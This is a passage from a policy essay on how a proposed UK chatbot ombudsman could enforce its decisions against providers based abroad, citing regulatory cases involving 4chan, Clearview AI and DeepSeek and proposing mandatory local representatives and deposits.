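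Referral only works if some regulator has a rule to enforce. Ofcom's duties do not cover every chatbot, and Britain has not created the single AI regulator that some parliamentarians want. A broken promise to customers might interest the consumer protection authorities, but a truthful provider whose product left people unable to sleep without it might have broken no rule. In that case the body could only publish its report and tell Parliament about the gap in the law.

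### Providers based abroad

Even a regulator that can impose large fines can struggle to enforce its decisions against a company in another country. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. Britain's Information Commissioner fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, more than three years after the fine.

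In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the authority still did not have the answers it had asked for.

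An ombudsman would be in a weaker position than any of these regulators. It could publish the refusal and draw an adverse inference, but a company with no British office, staff or bank account might be unaffected. The largest providers are easier to reach because they have offices in London and sell to British businesses and government departments that would not want a supplier that openly defied a public body. Small companion apps run from abroad would be the hardest to deal with, and some of their users may be among the most dependent.

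Legislators could require providers to accept the body's authority before they sell anything. The EU's AI Act already requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. A British law could require every provider above a certain number of users to name a representative in Britain, join the complaints scheme and pay a deposit to cover awards. The patient in Leeds could then collect her compensation from the deposit if the company refused to pay.

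If a provider refused to join, a regulator could ask a court to order app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with it. That should be rare, because cutting off a chatbot could hurt the people who depend on it most. A block would also do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. Governments could agree to enforce one another's awards and requests for evidence, but the United States might well object. In August 2025 the chairman of the FTC warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments could break US law. A request for one user's conversation log, made with that user's consent, should be easier to defend than a demand to change the product worldwide.
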